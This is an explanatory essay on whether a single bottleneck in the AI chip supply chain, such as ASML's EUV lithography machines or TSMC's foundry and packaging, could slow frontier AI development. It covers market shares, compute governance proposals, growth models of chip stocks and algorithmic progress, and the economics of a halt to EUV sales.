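# Can control of a single bottleneck in the chip supply chain slow frontier AI development?

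## The argument and the AI chip supply chain

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Companies train and run these systems in data centres on specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them working together. Compute means the computing power this takes and the chips that supply it. Making an AI chip takes many steps in several countries, and at some steps only one to three companies can do the work. Such a step is a chokepoint if its users cannot quickly replace it or design around it.

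Some people see these chokepoints as a way to slow AI development. Their argument runs like this:

1. Frontier AI needs very large amounts of compute, and each generation needs more than the last.
2. That compute comes from advanced chips, which nothing else can replace.
3. At least one step in making advanced chips has a single supplier, or very few.
4. That supplier, or the government with authority over it, can refuse to deliver.
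5. So that supplier or government can slow frontier AI.

Good evidence supports Premise 1. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Compute per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Each year, training compute grew about fourfold while compute per dollar rose by 30 or 40 per cent, so spending had to grow roughly threefold. The paper attributes the difference to increasingly large clusters of chips. Developers who must buy more chips every year and cannot wait for better ones have a lot to lose if deliveries stop. Their customers do too, because most AI compute is used to run finished models.

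The argument is weakest between steps 4 and 5. If a supplier refuses to deliver new chips, or new machines for making chips, everyone still has the chips and machines they already own, so the refusal may take a long time to have much effect.

People who accept the argument have different goals. To slow everyone, the supplier has to refuse every buyer, including companies in its own country, and one developer with another source of chips can defeat the effort. To slow one rival, the supplier keeps selling to everyone else, and success depends on the gap between the rival and the rest. Frontier development need not slow, and could even speed up, since in a shortage the chips that the rival cannot buy go to other customers. A third goal is to win concessions. One government threatens to withhold something, and the other gives way on tariffs or on some restriction of its own. This works best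 if deliveries never stop. An export control (a legal rule that forbids a sale abroad or requires a licence for it) might therefore set one country back by years without being evidence that the same chokepoint could slow the whole field.

### From design to data centre

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations. It describes a network with loops, where a company can be another's supplier in one deal and its customer in the next. A straight line is still a fair simplification of how a chip is physically made. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) traces the production of an accelerator, a processor specialised for AI arithmetic, from start to finish.

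The accelerator starts as a design, most often at Nvidia, an American company that relies on other companies to manufacture its chips. Its engineers lay out billions of transistors with electronic design automation software, which comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. AMD sells competing accelerators, and the big cloud companies design chips for their own use, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

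The design then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others in factories called fabs. The leading foundry is TSMC, a Taiwanese company. A fab builds up the circuit in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. For each layer, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. This step, called lithography, determines how fine the chip's features can be. The industry names each manufacturing generation, or node, in nanometres. A smaller number means a more advanced node, although the number no longer matches any real dimension on the chip.

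Makers of the most advanced chips use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. ASML and Japan's Nikon also sell machines for an older method, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which sends light of a longer wavelength through water. Fabs can use immersion machines to make chips at advanced nodes by multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several passes, but this costs more and causes more defects.

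Besides lithography machines, a fab needs equipment to deposit, etch, clean and inspect each layer, much of it from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Marciniak argues that these firms complement one another and are not interchangeable. A fab that cannot get one essential class of machine gains nothing from having the others, so chipmaking equipment has several chokepoints rather than one.

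Memory comes from different factories. An accelerator has to exchange data with its memory very fast, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The three major makers are SK Hynix and Samsung, which are South Korean, and Micron, which is American. Nvidia buys from all three.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit. Packaging used to be a low-technology finishing step, but connection speed, heat and the proportion of units that work now all depend on it. The most important packaging process for AI chips, CoWoS, belongs to TSMC, so the company controls two steps of the chain. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron mount the packages in servers, and companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the servers in data centres, with switches and optical links between them. Even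 a minor part can cause delays at this stage, because accelerators that have already arrived sit idle if the switches are late.

Every company or country that controls a chokepoint in the chip supply chain also depends on other suppliers. TSMC cannot operate without foreign machines, South Korea's memory makers import equipment and chemicals, and ASML buys optics and lasers from specialist suppliers. The United States is strong in design, software and equipment but depends on Asia for fabrication and memory. Marciniak calls this asymmetric interdependence. It creates many places to apply pressure to slow AI development, but whoever applies it risks retaliation.

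### Market shares and their limits

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and four equal firms score 2,500. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole AI supply chain and found that it is about 1,150 for AI models, measured by usage, and rises steeply further up the chain towards the machines that make the chips.

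Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives newer market shares for memory, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives them for foundries. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates who owns the finished chips.

| Step | Who holds it | Share | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Top three firms | 74% together | 2,030 | Akimitsu |
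| AI accelerators | Nvidia | 86% | no figure | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 10,000 | Akimitsu |
| Foundry work, all nodes | TSMC | 72.5% (Q2 2026) | about 5,350, from the shares | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% (Q2 2026) | about 3,900, from the shares | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
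| Cloud services | Top three firms | 63% together | 1,410 | Akimitsu |
| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% together (Q4 2025) | no figure | Epoch AI |

This table does not rank the chokepoints, partly because a company's share depends on how the market is defined, as the foundry row shows. TSMC has 72.5 per cent of the market as TrendForce defines it. IDC (2026), another market research firm, expects TSMC to have 44 per cent in 2026 of what it calls "Foundry 2.0", a wider market that also counts companies manufacturing their own non-memory chips. Neither figure isolates the advanced nodes that AI chips need. Akimitsu puts 92 per cent of leading-edge production in Taiwan, but that figure comes from a 2021 report. TSMC's rivals have advanced since then. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices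 on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC.

However, a foundry with an advanced process may not have room for new customers. TrendForce describes TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre lines as fully booked in the second quarter, and TechInsights reports a shortage of leading-edge capacity across the industry. TSMC took in about $40 billion that quarter, against $3.3 billion for Samsung's foundry business. In *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, 박 (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that advanced nodes, those of 7 nanometres and below, made up 79 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter. If TSMC turned its AI customers away, its rivals could take on only a small share of them for years. TSMC therefore does look like a chokepoint, and the lack of spare capacity elsewhere is much stronger evidence for this than the 72.5 per cent figure.

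Nvidia's high market share overstates its power. It supplies about 86 per cent of accelerators, yet Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of chips it had designed itself. If Nvidia refused to supply chips, most developers would suffer badly, but Google, one of the largest, would keep much of its supply. Google would find it harder to escape a refusal further up the chain, by the foundry or the maker of the lithography machines.

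Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, SK Hynix's share of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market fell from 64 to 50 per cent, while Samsung's rose from 15 to 33. Buyers can evidently get more HBM from a second supplier within about a year, at least while that supplier is expanding. SK Hynix alone is therefore a weaker chokepoint than its half of the market would suggest, though the three HBM makers acting together would be a very strong one.

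Akimitsu cautions that, in general, a large market share does not necessarily give a supplier power if newcomers can enter easily or the buyer is also powerful. Marciniak adds practical questions: what it costs to switch suppliers, how long a new supplier needs to pass the customer's tests, how much stock buyers hold, and how many years new capacity takes to build. Even a cheap chemical can hold up production if it must meet a very demanding purity standard and customers need a long time to approve a new source. Statistics on finished products may not show how much production depends on such a chemical.

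Nor will a high price necessarily do the work of a refusal. Akimitsu uses a standard result from the theory of production. If C is the cost of a product, p the price of one input, and θ the share of the product's cost that goes on that input, then

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

A 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. If an input makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about 0.1 per cent to the chip's cost, which no developer would notice. Stopping its delivery, however, could stop production of the chip altogether. Control of a small input can therefore slow development only by limiting the quantity supplied. For finished accelerators, a price rise alone would have a noticeable effect, because hardware dominates the cost of owning an AI data centre.

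### Who has made the argument

Khan (2019) made an early and detailed version of the argument in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The paper called lithography equipment "the primary choke-point in China's AI chip supply chain". Leading AI chips needed nodes of 16 nanometres or smaller. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold lithography machines for those nodes, and only American and Japanese companies sold the advanced deposition, etching and process-control tools. If the three governments all refused export licences, Khan reasoned, Chinese fabs would eventually fall back to 90 nanometres at best. Khan thought China very unlikely to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, mainly because it lacked know-how that engineers gain only by doing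 the work.

Khan proposed withholding chipmaking machines from China while letting it keep buying chips, including AI chips, from the United States and its allies, so that it stayed dependent on them. This would slow China's chip industry and give those countries leverage to use later, meaning the ability to change what another party does by withholding something it needs. Khan also warned that equipment companies would lose sales (China accounted for 15 per cent of ASML's revenue and 30 per cent of Applied Materials' in 2019), that some might move operations to countries without controls, and that China might retaliate.

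Yglesias (2022), in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, proposed using the same Dutch monopoly to constrain AI companies everywhere. A company that adopts burdensome safety practices risks losing to a competitor that does not. The usual remedy is a law that binds them all, but a national law would not bind Chinese companies. China also has its own chip designers and fabs, so even losing Western and Taiwanese chips would not stop it. Yglesias wrote that the fabs for modern chips all use EUV lithography, which took ASML 17 years and $9 billion to develop. A rule tied to those machines might therefore constrain companies that a national regulator could not.

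The claim about fabs is a little too strong. Immersion machines with multipatterning can produce fairly advanced chips, and Sastry and colleagues mention the view that high-end chips can be made without EUV, though much less efficiently. Still, extending the argument from one rival to everyone made it attractive to people who worry about AI itself rather than about China. It also raised the question of who would impose the restriction. One candidate is the European Union, since ASML is Dutch, its optics come from Carl Zeiss in Germany, and the EU has few frontier developers of its own to protect. An export ban on machines and optics would not stop chip production at once, because owners could keep running their existing machines for as long as they could maintain them.

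A private company could also slow AI development. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, an undated essay from a group that researches the future of AI, imagines an industry in which one company makes all the processors, another maintains the operating systems, a third collects the training data, a fourth trains the base models and a fifth refines them. Any of the five could slow development if it decided AI was getting frightening, because the others would have no competitor to turn to. If a single company did all five jobs, a slowdown would depend on that company's caution alone. AI Impacts therefore favours a monopoly at each level, with a different owner for each. This is close to the reverse of normal antitrust policy, which tends to tolerate mergers between a company and its supplier and to resist mergers between competitors.

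According to the essay, none of the five could stop progress completely, because progress can be made in several ways. But the scheme does solve a problem with voluntary pauses, which is that an AI developer's competitors carry on when it pauses. If a sole supplier pauses, all its customers slow down whether they agree or not. Real companies fit the scheme imperfectly. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres and trains models, but even Google does not make lithography machines.

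Sastry and colleagues, who treat the subject most fully, ask what governments could do with compute in general. They argue that compute suits regulation for four reasons. It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because chips have known specifications and an inspector can count them. And its supply chain is extremely concentrated. Algorithms and data lack most of these properties. Anyone can copy them almost for free once they are published, and the American government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

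Among a dozen possible uses of compute, they consider changing the overall pace of AI, and they sketch two ways to do it. The first is a quota, a simple but crude limit on how many AI chips the industry may produce each year. Prices would rise, hurting the poorest users most, and chipmakers might lose profits and fight the rule. Investment in new fabs would also fall, so lifting the quota later might bring no extra chips for years. The second is a compute reserve, which is meant to avoid that fall in investment. A government or group of governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market value, then sell them or rent them out at whatever rate seemed safe. In one example, the reserve releases half of each order and holds the other half for at least six months. Fabs would keep their incentive to expand, but a great deal of power would be concentrated in the hands of whoever runs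 the reserve.

Both schemes would slow the growth of compute and leave existing chips in place. Both need far more than one determined supplier, because some authority has to set the rate of growth for years and defend it against companies and governments that want more compute. Sastry and colleagues differ on how desirable such controls are, and they warn that better algorithms, better hardware and evasion would all weaken them over time.

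The supply chain concentration that supports the argument may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats it as something governments could lose, and notes that a new method of making AI chips without today's enormous fabs would make production much harder to track. According to the paper, such a method is unlikely in the near term, and monitoring new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold.

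## How losing an input slows AI development

Chips and chipmaking machines last for years, so customers can keep working after a supplier stops delivering, but they lose growth. A simple model shows how much they lose when different inputs stop.

Suppose the world's fabs have M working machines, and each machine makes chips with a total computing power of q per year. The year's new chips, N, are then

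N = q × M

Owners add these chips to their working stock, S, and retire a fraction d of the old ones:

S next year = (1 − d) × S + N

Chips differ in quality, so N and S must be measured in computing power rather than number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* converts every type of chip into an equivalent number of H100s. It counts the roughly 148,000 A100s that Nvidia made in the first quarter of 2022 as about 47,000 H100s, which are a later model.

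The other quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A, which is how much AI capability a given amount of compute yields. If new methods let a developer train an equally capable system with half the compute, A has doubled. Multiplying it by the stock gives effective compute:

effective compute = A × S

If toolmakers stop delivering new machines, M stops growing and yearly chip output levels off. The stock of chips still grows, but by the same amount each year. If chips stop arriving, N falls to zero and the stock stays the same or shrinks slowly as chips fail. If toolmakers stop servicing the machines they have already sold, M falls as machines break down, and chip output falls with it.

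The table shows this with illustrative numbers. Before the cut, the chip stock and algorithmic efficiency each tripled every year. No chips retire, so chips made in the year before the cut were two-thirds of the stock when the cut began. Fabs without servicing lose half of their remaining output each year.

| What stops | Chip stock now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Effective compute after 3 years |
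|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 729 |
| New machines | 1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3 | 81 |
| New machines and servicing | 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 43 |
| New chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 27 |

If the supply of new chips stops, effective compute grows threefold a year instead of ninefold, so progress that used to take one year takes two. This is a severe slowdown, but after three years developers still have 27 times the effective compute they started with.

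The figure for machines probably overstates the effect because it leaves out two ways to increase AI computing power without adding machines. Fabs can move production lines from phone chips to AI chips, and designers can get more computing power out of each wafer.

More generally, if the stock used to grow by a factor of s each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, then after chips stop, one year's worth of the old progress takes

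1 + (ln s / ln a) years

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold a year. An estimate of threefold annual growth in chips is therefore slightly too high.

The model also treats the world's chips as one pool, though frontier developers use only part of it. Epoch AI estimates that three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this has let the top developers' compute grow faster than the world's stock. If the three could outbid everyone else for all the existing chips, their compute would rise three- to fivefold, equal to 13 to 18 months of growth at a threefold yearly rate. A global halt might therefore hurt other users of AI well before it hurt frontier developers.

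### Why cuts further upstream take longer

Epoch AI has estimated how long each kind of expansion takes. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and building a data centre takes one to two years. A major upgrade to a fab takes about two years, and a new advanced fab takes four to five. The equipment for an upgrade takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing it and getting most of the fab's chips to work takes the remaining time.

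If machine deliveries stopped today, chip output would keep rising for perhaps six to twelve months while fabs brought the last machines into use. Output would then level off, though the total stock of chips would keep growing. Developers would notice a halt to chip deliveries much sooner, once they had installed the chips already on their way.

The damage from an upstream cut is also harder to repair. Suppose a government blocks chip deliveries for two years while the fabs keep working. The chips pile up in warehouses, and buyers can have them soon after the ban ends. If the government blocks machines instead, nobody makes the chips those machines would have produced, and fabs need years to catch up. Finding another supplier is also harder upstream. Google can design its own chips instead of buying Nvidia's, but a foundry that needs EUV machines can buy them only from ASML.

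Blocking new machines is therefore a poor way to stop AI development in an emergency, though it works better for slowing it over a decade. Of these cuts, only ending service and spare parts reduces fabs' existing output, and how quickly output falls depends on how long the machines can run without them.

### Whether algorithms keep improving

In the table, algorithmic efficiency triples every year regardless of chip supply. Estimates of the true rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold gain per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

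The highest estimate, 60-fold a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Matching a level of capability can take much less compute than reaching it first, because a developer can train its model on the outputs of a better one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it learned from, with 3 per cent of the training compute. The 60-fold estimate is therefore more relevant to slowing one rival than to slowing the frontier.

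How much a halt in chip production slows AI progress depends on how fast algorithms improve. If chips were growing 2.5-fold a year before the halt, a year of progress at the old pace would take 2.3 years with algorithms improving twofold a year, 1.4 years with tenfold improvement, and 1.2 years with 60-fold improvement. At the 60-fold rate, even a complete halt would slow progress so little that it would barely be worth the effort.

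But would algorithms go on improving at the same rate without new chips? Researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute alone. With X for experimental compute, the model is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

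Here β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ reflects how much extra compute helps. Both are positive. While X grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of X. Once X stops growing, the growth rate of A falls towards zero. If β and λ both equal 1 and A had been tripling every year, then after three years without new chips A would be 4.3 times its starting value instead of 27 times. Effective compute in the table's bottom row would also be 4.3.

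Whitfill and colleagues used the model to forecast the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, if growth in research compute halves, so does growth in the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they projected that agents would manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

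A comparison of larger and smaller versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, tested part of the model. The time horizon rose much as expected over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The comparison did not test the model's most important assumption, that experiments rather than researchers limit algorithmic progress.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found another way in which algorithmic progress depends on compute. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main improvements from a small model to see how much each had contributed. Even counting other improvements from the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at that size. Most of the rest seems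 to come from changes that help more as training runs grow, above all the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformers used today. If so, much of the progress came from a few ideas whose benefits grew with compute, rather than from steady invention, and those gains would stop if compute stopped growing.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusion requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI also says that AI capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likely reason.

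If experiments become scarce, more or better researchers might compensate by choosing them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, from the spending of OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity measures how readily companies replace one input with another when relative prices change. Extra research labour can largely make up for missing compute if σ is above 1, but achieves almost nothing without extra compute if σ is near 0.

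They got both answers, depending on how they measured research compute. They estimated σ at 2.58 using raw compute, and at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its frontier models. The question remains open, because they had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year.

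Even the second estimate gives less support than it seems to for the idea that a chip halt would slow AI development. Near-frontier experiments need more compute over time because frontier models keep growing. If chips stopped arriving and frontier models stopped growing, developers could run as many of these experiments as before. Under this estimate, the halt would then not slow algorithmic progress, although adding researchers could not speed it up.

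### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. According to Lorica's summary of the results, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

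With the illustrative numbers, doubling the pace of progress turns ninefold annual growth in effective compute into 81-fold growth (9²). If chips still grow threefold a year, algorithms must be improving 27-fold. Stopping chip growth would then cut growth in effective compute from 81-fold to 27-fold, which is still much faster than the ninefold growth before AI systems began to help.

That holds only if AI researchers can keep up their pace without more chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redacted evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks.

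Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has every reason to buy more compute for testing them, and METR's result about training compute does not rule this out. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

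Under this formula, tripling research compute alone raises the pace by 64 per cent, and tripling labour alone by 83 per cent. Tadepalli concludes that AI assistance accounts for less than half of the acceleration, and that regulators who want to slow AI should restrict research compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts METR's estimate but also treats experiments as a constraint. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally, AI must have sped up research labour four- to ninefold to double overall progress, and probably about tenfold by now, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

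AI systems that do research also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute that developers use for experiments, for running these systems, and for training, and treats each as a possible bottleneck. If the supply of new chips stops, total compute stops growing, but developers can move chips from one use to another or take them away from paying customers. Keeping the AI researchers working may not require many chips. *The Closing Window* points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training and only a few to run. It concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well as compute.

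### Five conditions for leverage

A chokepoint gives its holder leverage over the users if five conditions hold:

1. The users have no quick substitute.
2. They have small stocks, counting machines and chips in use as well as those in storage.
3. Building an alternative takes a long time.
4. The holder can bear the lost sales and any retaliation.
5. The holder is willing to act.

The theory behind these conditions comes from Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which studied how large countries, Nazi Germany in particular, gained power over smaller trading partners. Hirschman separated two benefits of trade to a powerful country. The supply effect is that imports make the country stronger. The influence effect is that its partners come to depend on the trade, so it can pressure them by threatening to interrupt it. This influence is greater the more a partner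 gains from the trade, and the longer and more painful it would be to find other markets or do without. For the large country to have this influence, the trade also has to matter much more to the small country than to the large one.

ASML's and TSMC's customers need them badly, but a handful of those customers account for much of each company's revenue. Stopping all sales would ruin either company unless a government covered its losses. Refusing to supply one customer would cost far less, because the others would keep buying.

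Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can use it to watch what others do or to cut them off. One of their main cases is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. Farrell and Newman stress that a government needs legal authority over the hub and institutions capable of using it. A country may host a vital company and still lack the laws, expertise or political will to use it against other countries.

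Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States applies its export controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology or software. A company and more than one government can therefore control the same chokepoint, and they may want different things.

Banks feel a cut-off from SWIFT at once because they use its messaging service every day and cannot store it. Most cut-offs in the chip supply chain take longer to have an effect. A fab, for example, can keep using a lithography machine for years after the last delivery. Machine servicing is more like SWIFT than machine sales are, and so is computing power rented over the internet, which the data centre's owner can cut off immediately.

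### Using a chokepoint and threatening to use it

Buyers normally have little reason to replace a good supplier, because the alternative is expensive to develop, worse at first, and without customers. A threat to the supply can make the alternative worth building. Suppose it would cost $10 billion, and losing the supply would cost the buyer $50 billion. If the buyer sees a 5 per cent chance of losing the supply, the expected loss is $2.5 billion and the alternative is not worth building. Above 20 per cent, the expected loss exceeds the cost of the alternative, so building it is worthwhile. Governments often start at a lower probability, because they also count the military risk of depending on a rival.

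Cutting off the supply removes any doubt that it could be lost, and it gives the new producer customers as well as money. Firms that would never have bought an inferior machine or chip now have to, and the producer learns from making and repairing what it sells. A young domestic industry struggles to compete with cheap, reliable imports, which is one reason to keep selling chips to China, as Khan proposed.

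A threat also gives buyers time to stockpile, which weakens the second condition before the holder cuts off supply. *The Closing Window* expects governments to stockpile compute if they foresee a global ban on advanced AI. A holder that wants to slow development may therefore do best to act without warning, while one that wants concessions has to bargain with the threat and accept that the other side will start preparing.

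How much the eventual loss of the chokepoint matters also depends on the holder's aim. A government that wants to slow AI development for ten years succeeds if an alternative takes ten years to build, even though it then loses the chokepoint. The same loss would be a failure for a government that hopes to extract concessions repeatedly.

### Raising prices

A holder could raise its price instead of refusing to sell. Akimitsu's formula shows that this has little effect when the input makes up a tiny part of a chip's cost. A higher price for finished AI chips does reduce how many a developer can afford. If the price doubles, a developer with a fixed budget buys half as many chips each year. If its purchases had been tripling every year, the developer reaches any given level of purchases less than eight months later than otherwise. Purchases then grow as fast as before, so a single price rise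 delays development only once. The price would have to keep rising every year to hold down the rate of growth.

Raising prices hurts the holder of a bottleneck less than refusing to sell, because the holder keeps its customers and some of its income. It also provokes less retaliation, and a modest increase may leave an alternative source too expensive to be worth building. But a uniform price rise would restrain frontier developers least. They are among the richest buyers of chips, with total AI investment close to $1 trillion a year, and would keep buying after universities and small companies had given up. A refusal to sell, by contrast, can target a rival or a frontier developer.

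## A halt to sales of EUV lithography machines

A higher price for EUV machines would do almost nothing to slow AI development. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research company SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*) that about $1.2 billion worth of the machines can make enough AI chips in a year to fill a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power. He put the cost of the finished data centre at about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, the data centre would cost at most 2.4 per cent more, and the actual increase would be much smaller because the machines keep making chips for years.

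Slowing AI at this point in the supply chain therefore requires stopping deliveries. Either ASML would have to refuse every customer in every country, or Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, would have to refuse to supply ASML. A halt by Zeiss would take slightly longer to work, because ASML could finish any machines whose mirrors it already had. Whether the Dutch government could order a halt is a legal and political question. The effects of a halt can mostly be calculated, though some of the numbers are very uncertain.

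### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, which is a stencil for one layer of the chip, and projects a shrunken image of it onto the wafer. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives the standard formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process. An immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so λ/NA is 143 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, so λ/NA is 41 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives 13 nanometres as the finest feature a standard EUV machine can print, which implies a k₁ of about 0.32. With the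 same k₁, the finest feature an immersion machine could print would be about 45 nanometres. Fabs can close much of that gap by multipatterning.

Light with such a short wavelength is hard to produce and steer. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The light comes from droplets of molten tin. According to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by a Harvard researcher who signs only as Dylan, a laser hits 50,000 droplets a second, each of them twice, and heats the tin to about 220,000 °C. Patel describes three hits per droplet. Each mirror has hundreds of layers, each nanometres thick, and a small flaw in the layers or the mirror's curve can spoil the image.

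The machine prints one rectangle of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, dozens of times per wafer. It accelerates the mask and the wafer in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity. Even so, Patel says, each layer must line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres. TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026) reports a price of up to about $400 million and more than 100,000 parts. The machine is about the size of a double-decker bus.

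### Why only ASML makes them

ASML's monopoly is partly due to luck. In 1996 the US Congress cut funding for EUV research, and Intel formed a consortium to continue it. ASML and Zeiss started a European consortium in 1998, and the two groups merged in 1999. Tensions between the United States and Japan kept out Nikon and Canon, the obvious competitors. ASML got a licence to build EUV machines, and in 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also had a licence. According to Dylan, this left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

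Patents are now probably a smaller obstacle for a competitor than the cost and time of development. Dylan cites estimates that EUV cost tens of billions of dollars to develop, well above Yglesias's figure of $9 billion. Patel says that ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production, so a competitor that built a working prototype tomorrow would probably still be years from selling useful numbers of machines. Outside China, the natural candidates are still Nikon and Canon, and TechSpot reports that both have stayed with DUV.

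Chipmakers could also get around the monopoly by printing patterns without EUV light. Canon has invested for years in nanoimprint lithography, which presses a stamp into a soft coating on the wafer. The stamp has to keep its nanometre-sized features intact through repeated use, and Dylan describes its wear as an unsolved problem. Analysts do not expect nanoimprint to replace EUV for leading-edge chips soon. Patterns can also be drawn with many electron beams at once, or formed by materials that arrange themselves into regular patterns, but both methods have difficulties of their own. A halt would bring all these methods new customers, but none looks ready to make up for the lost EUV machines within a few years.

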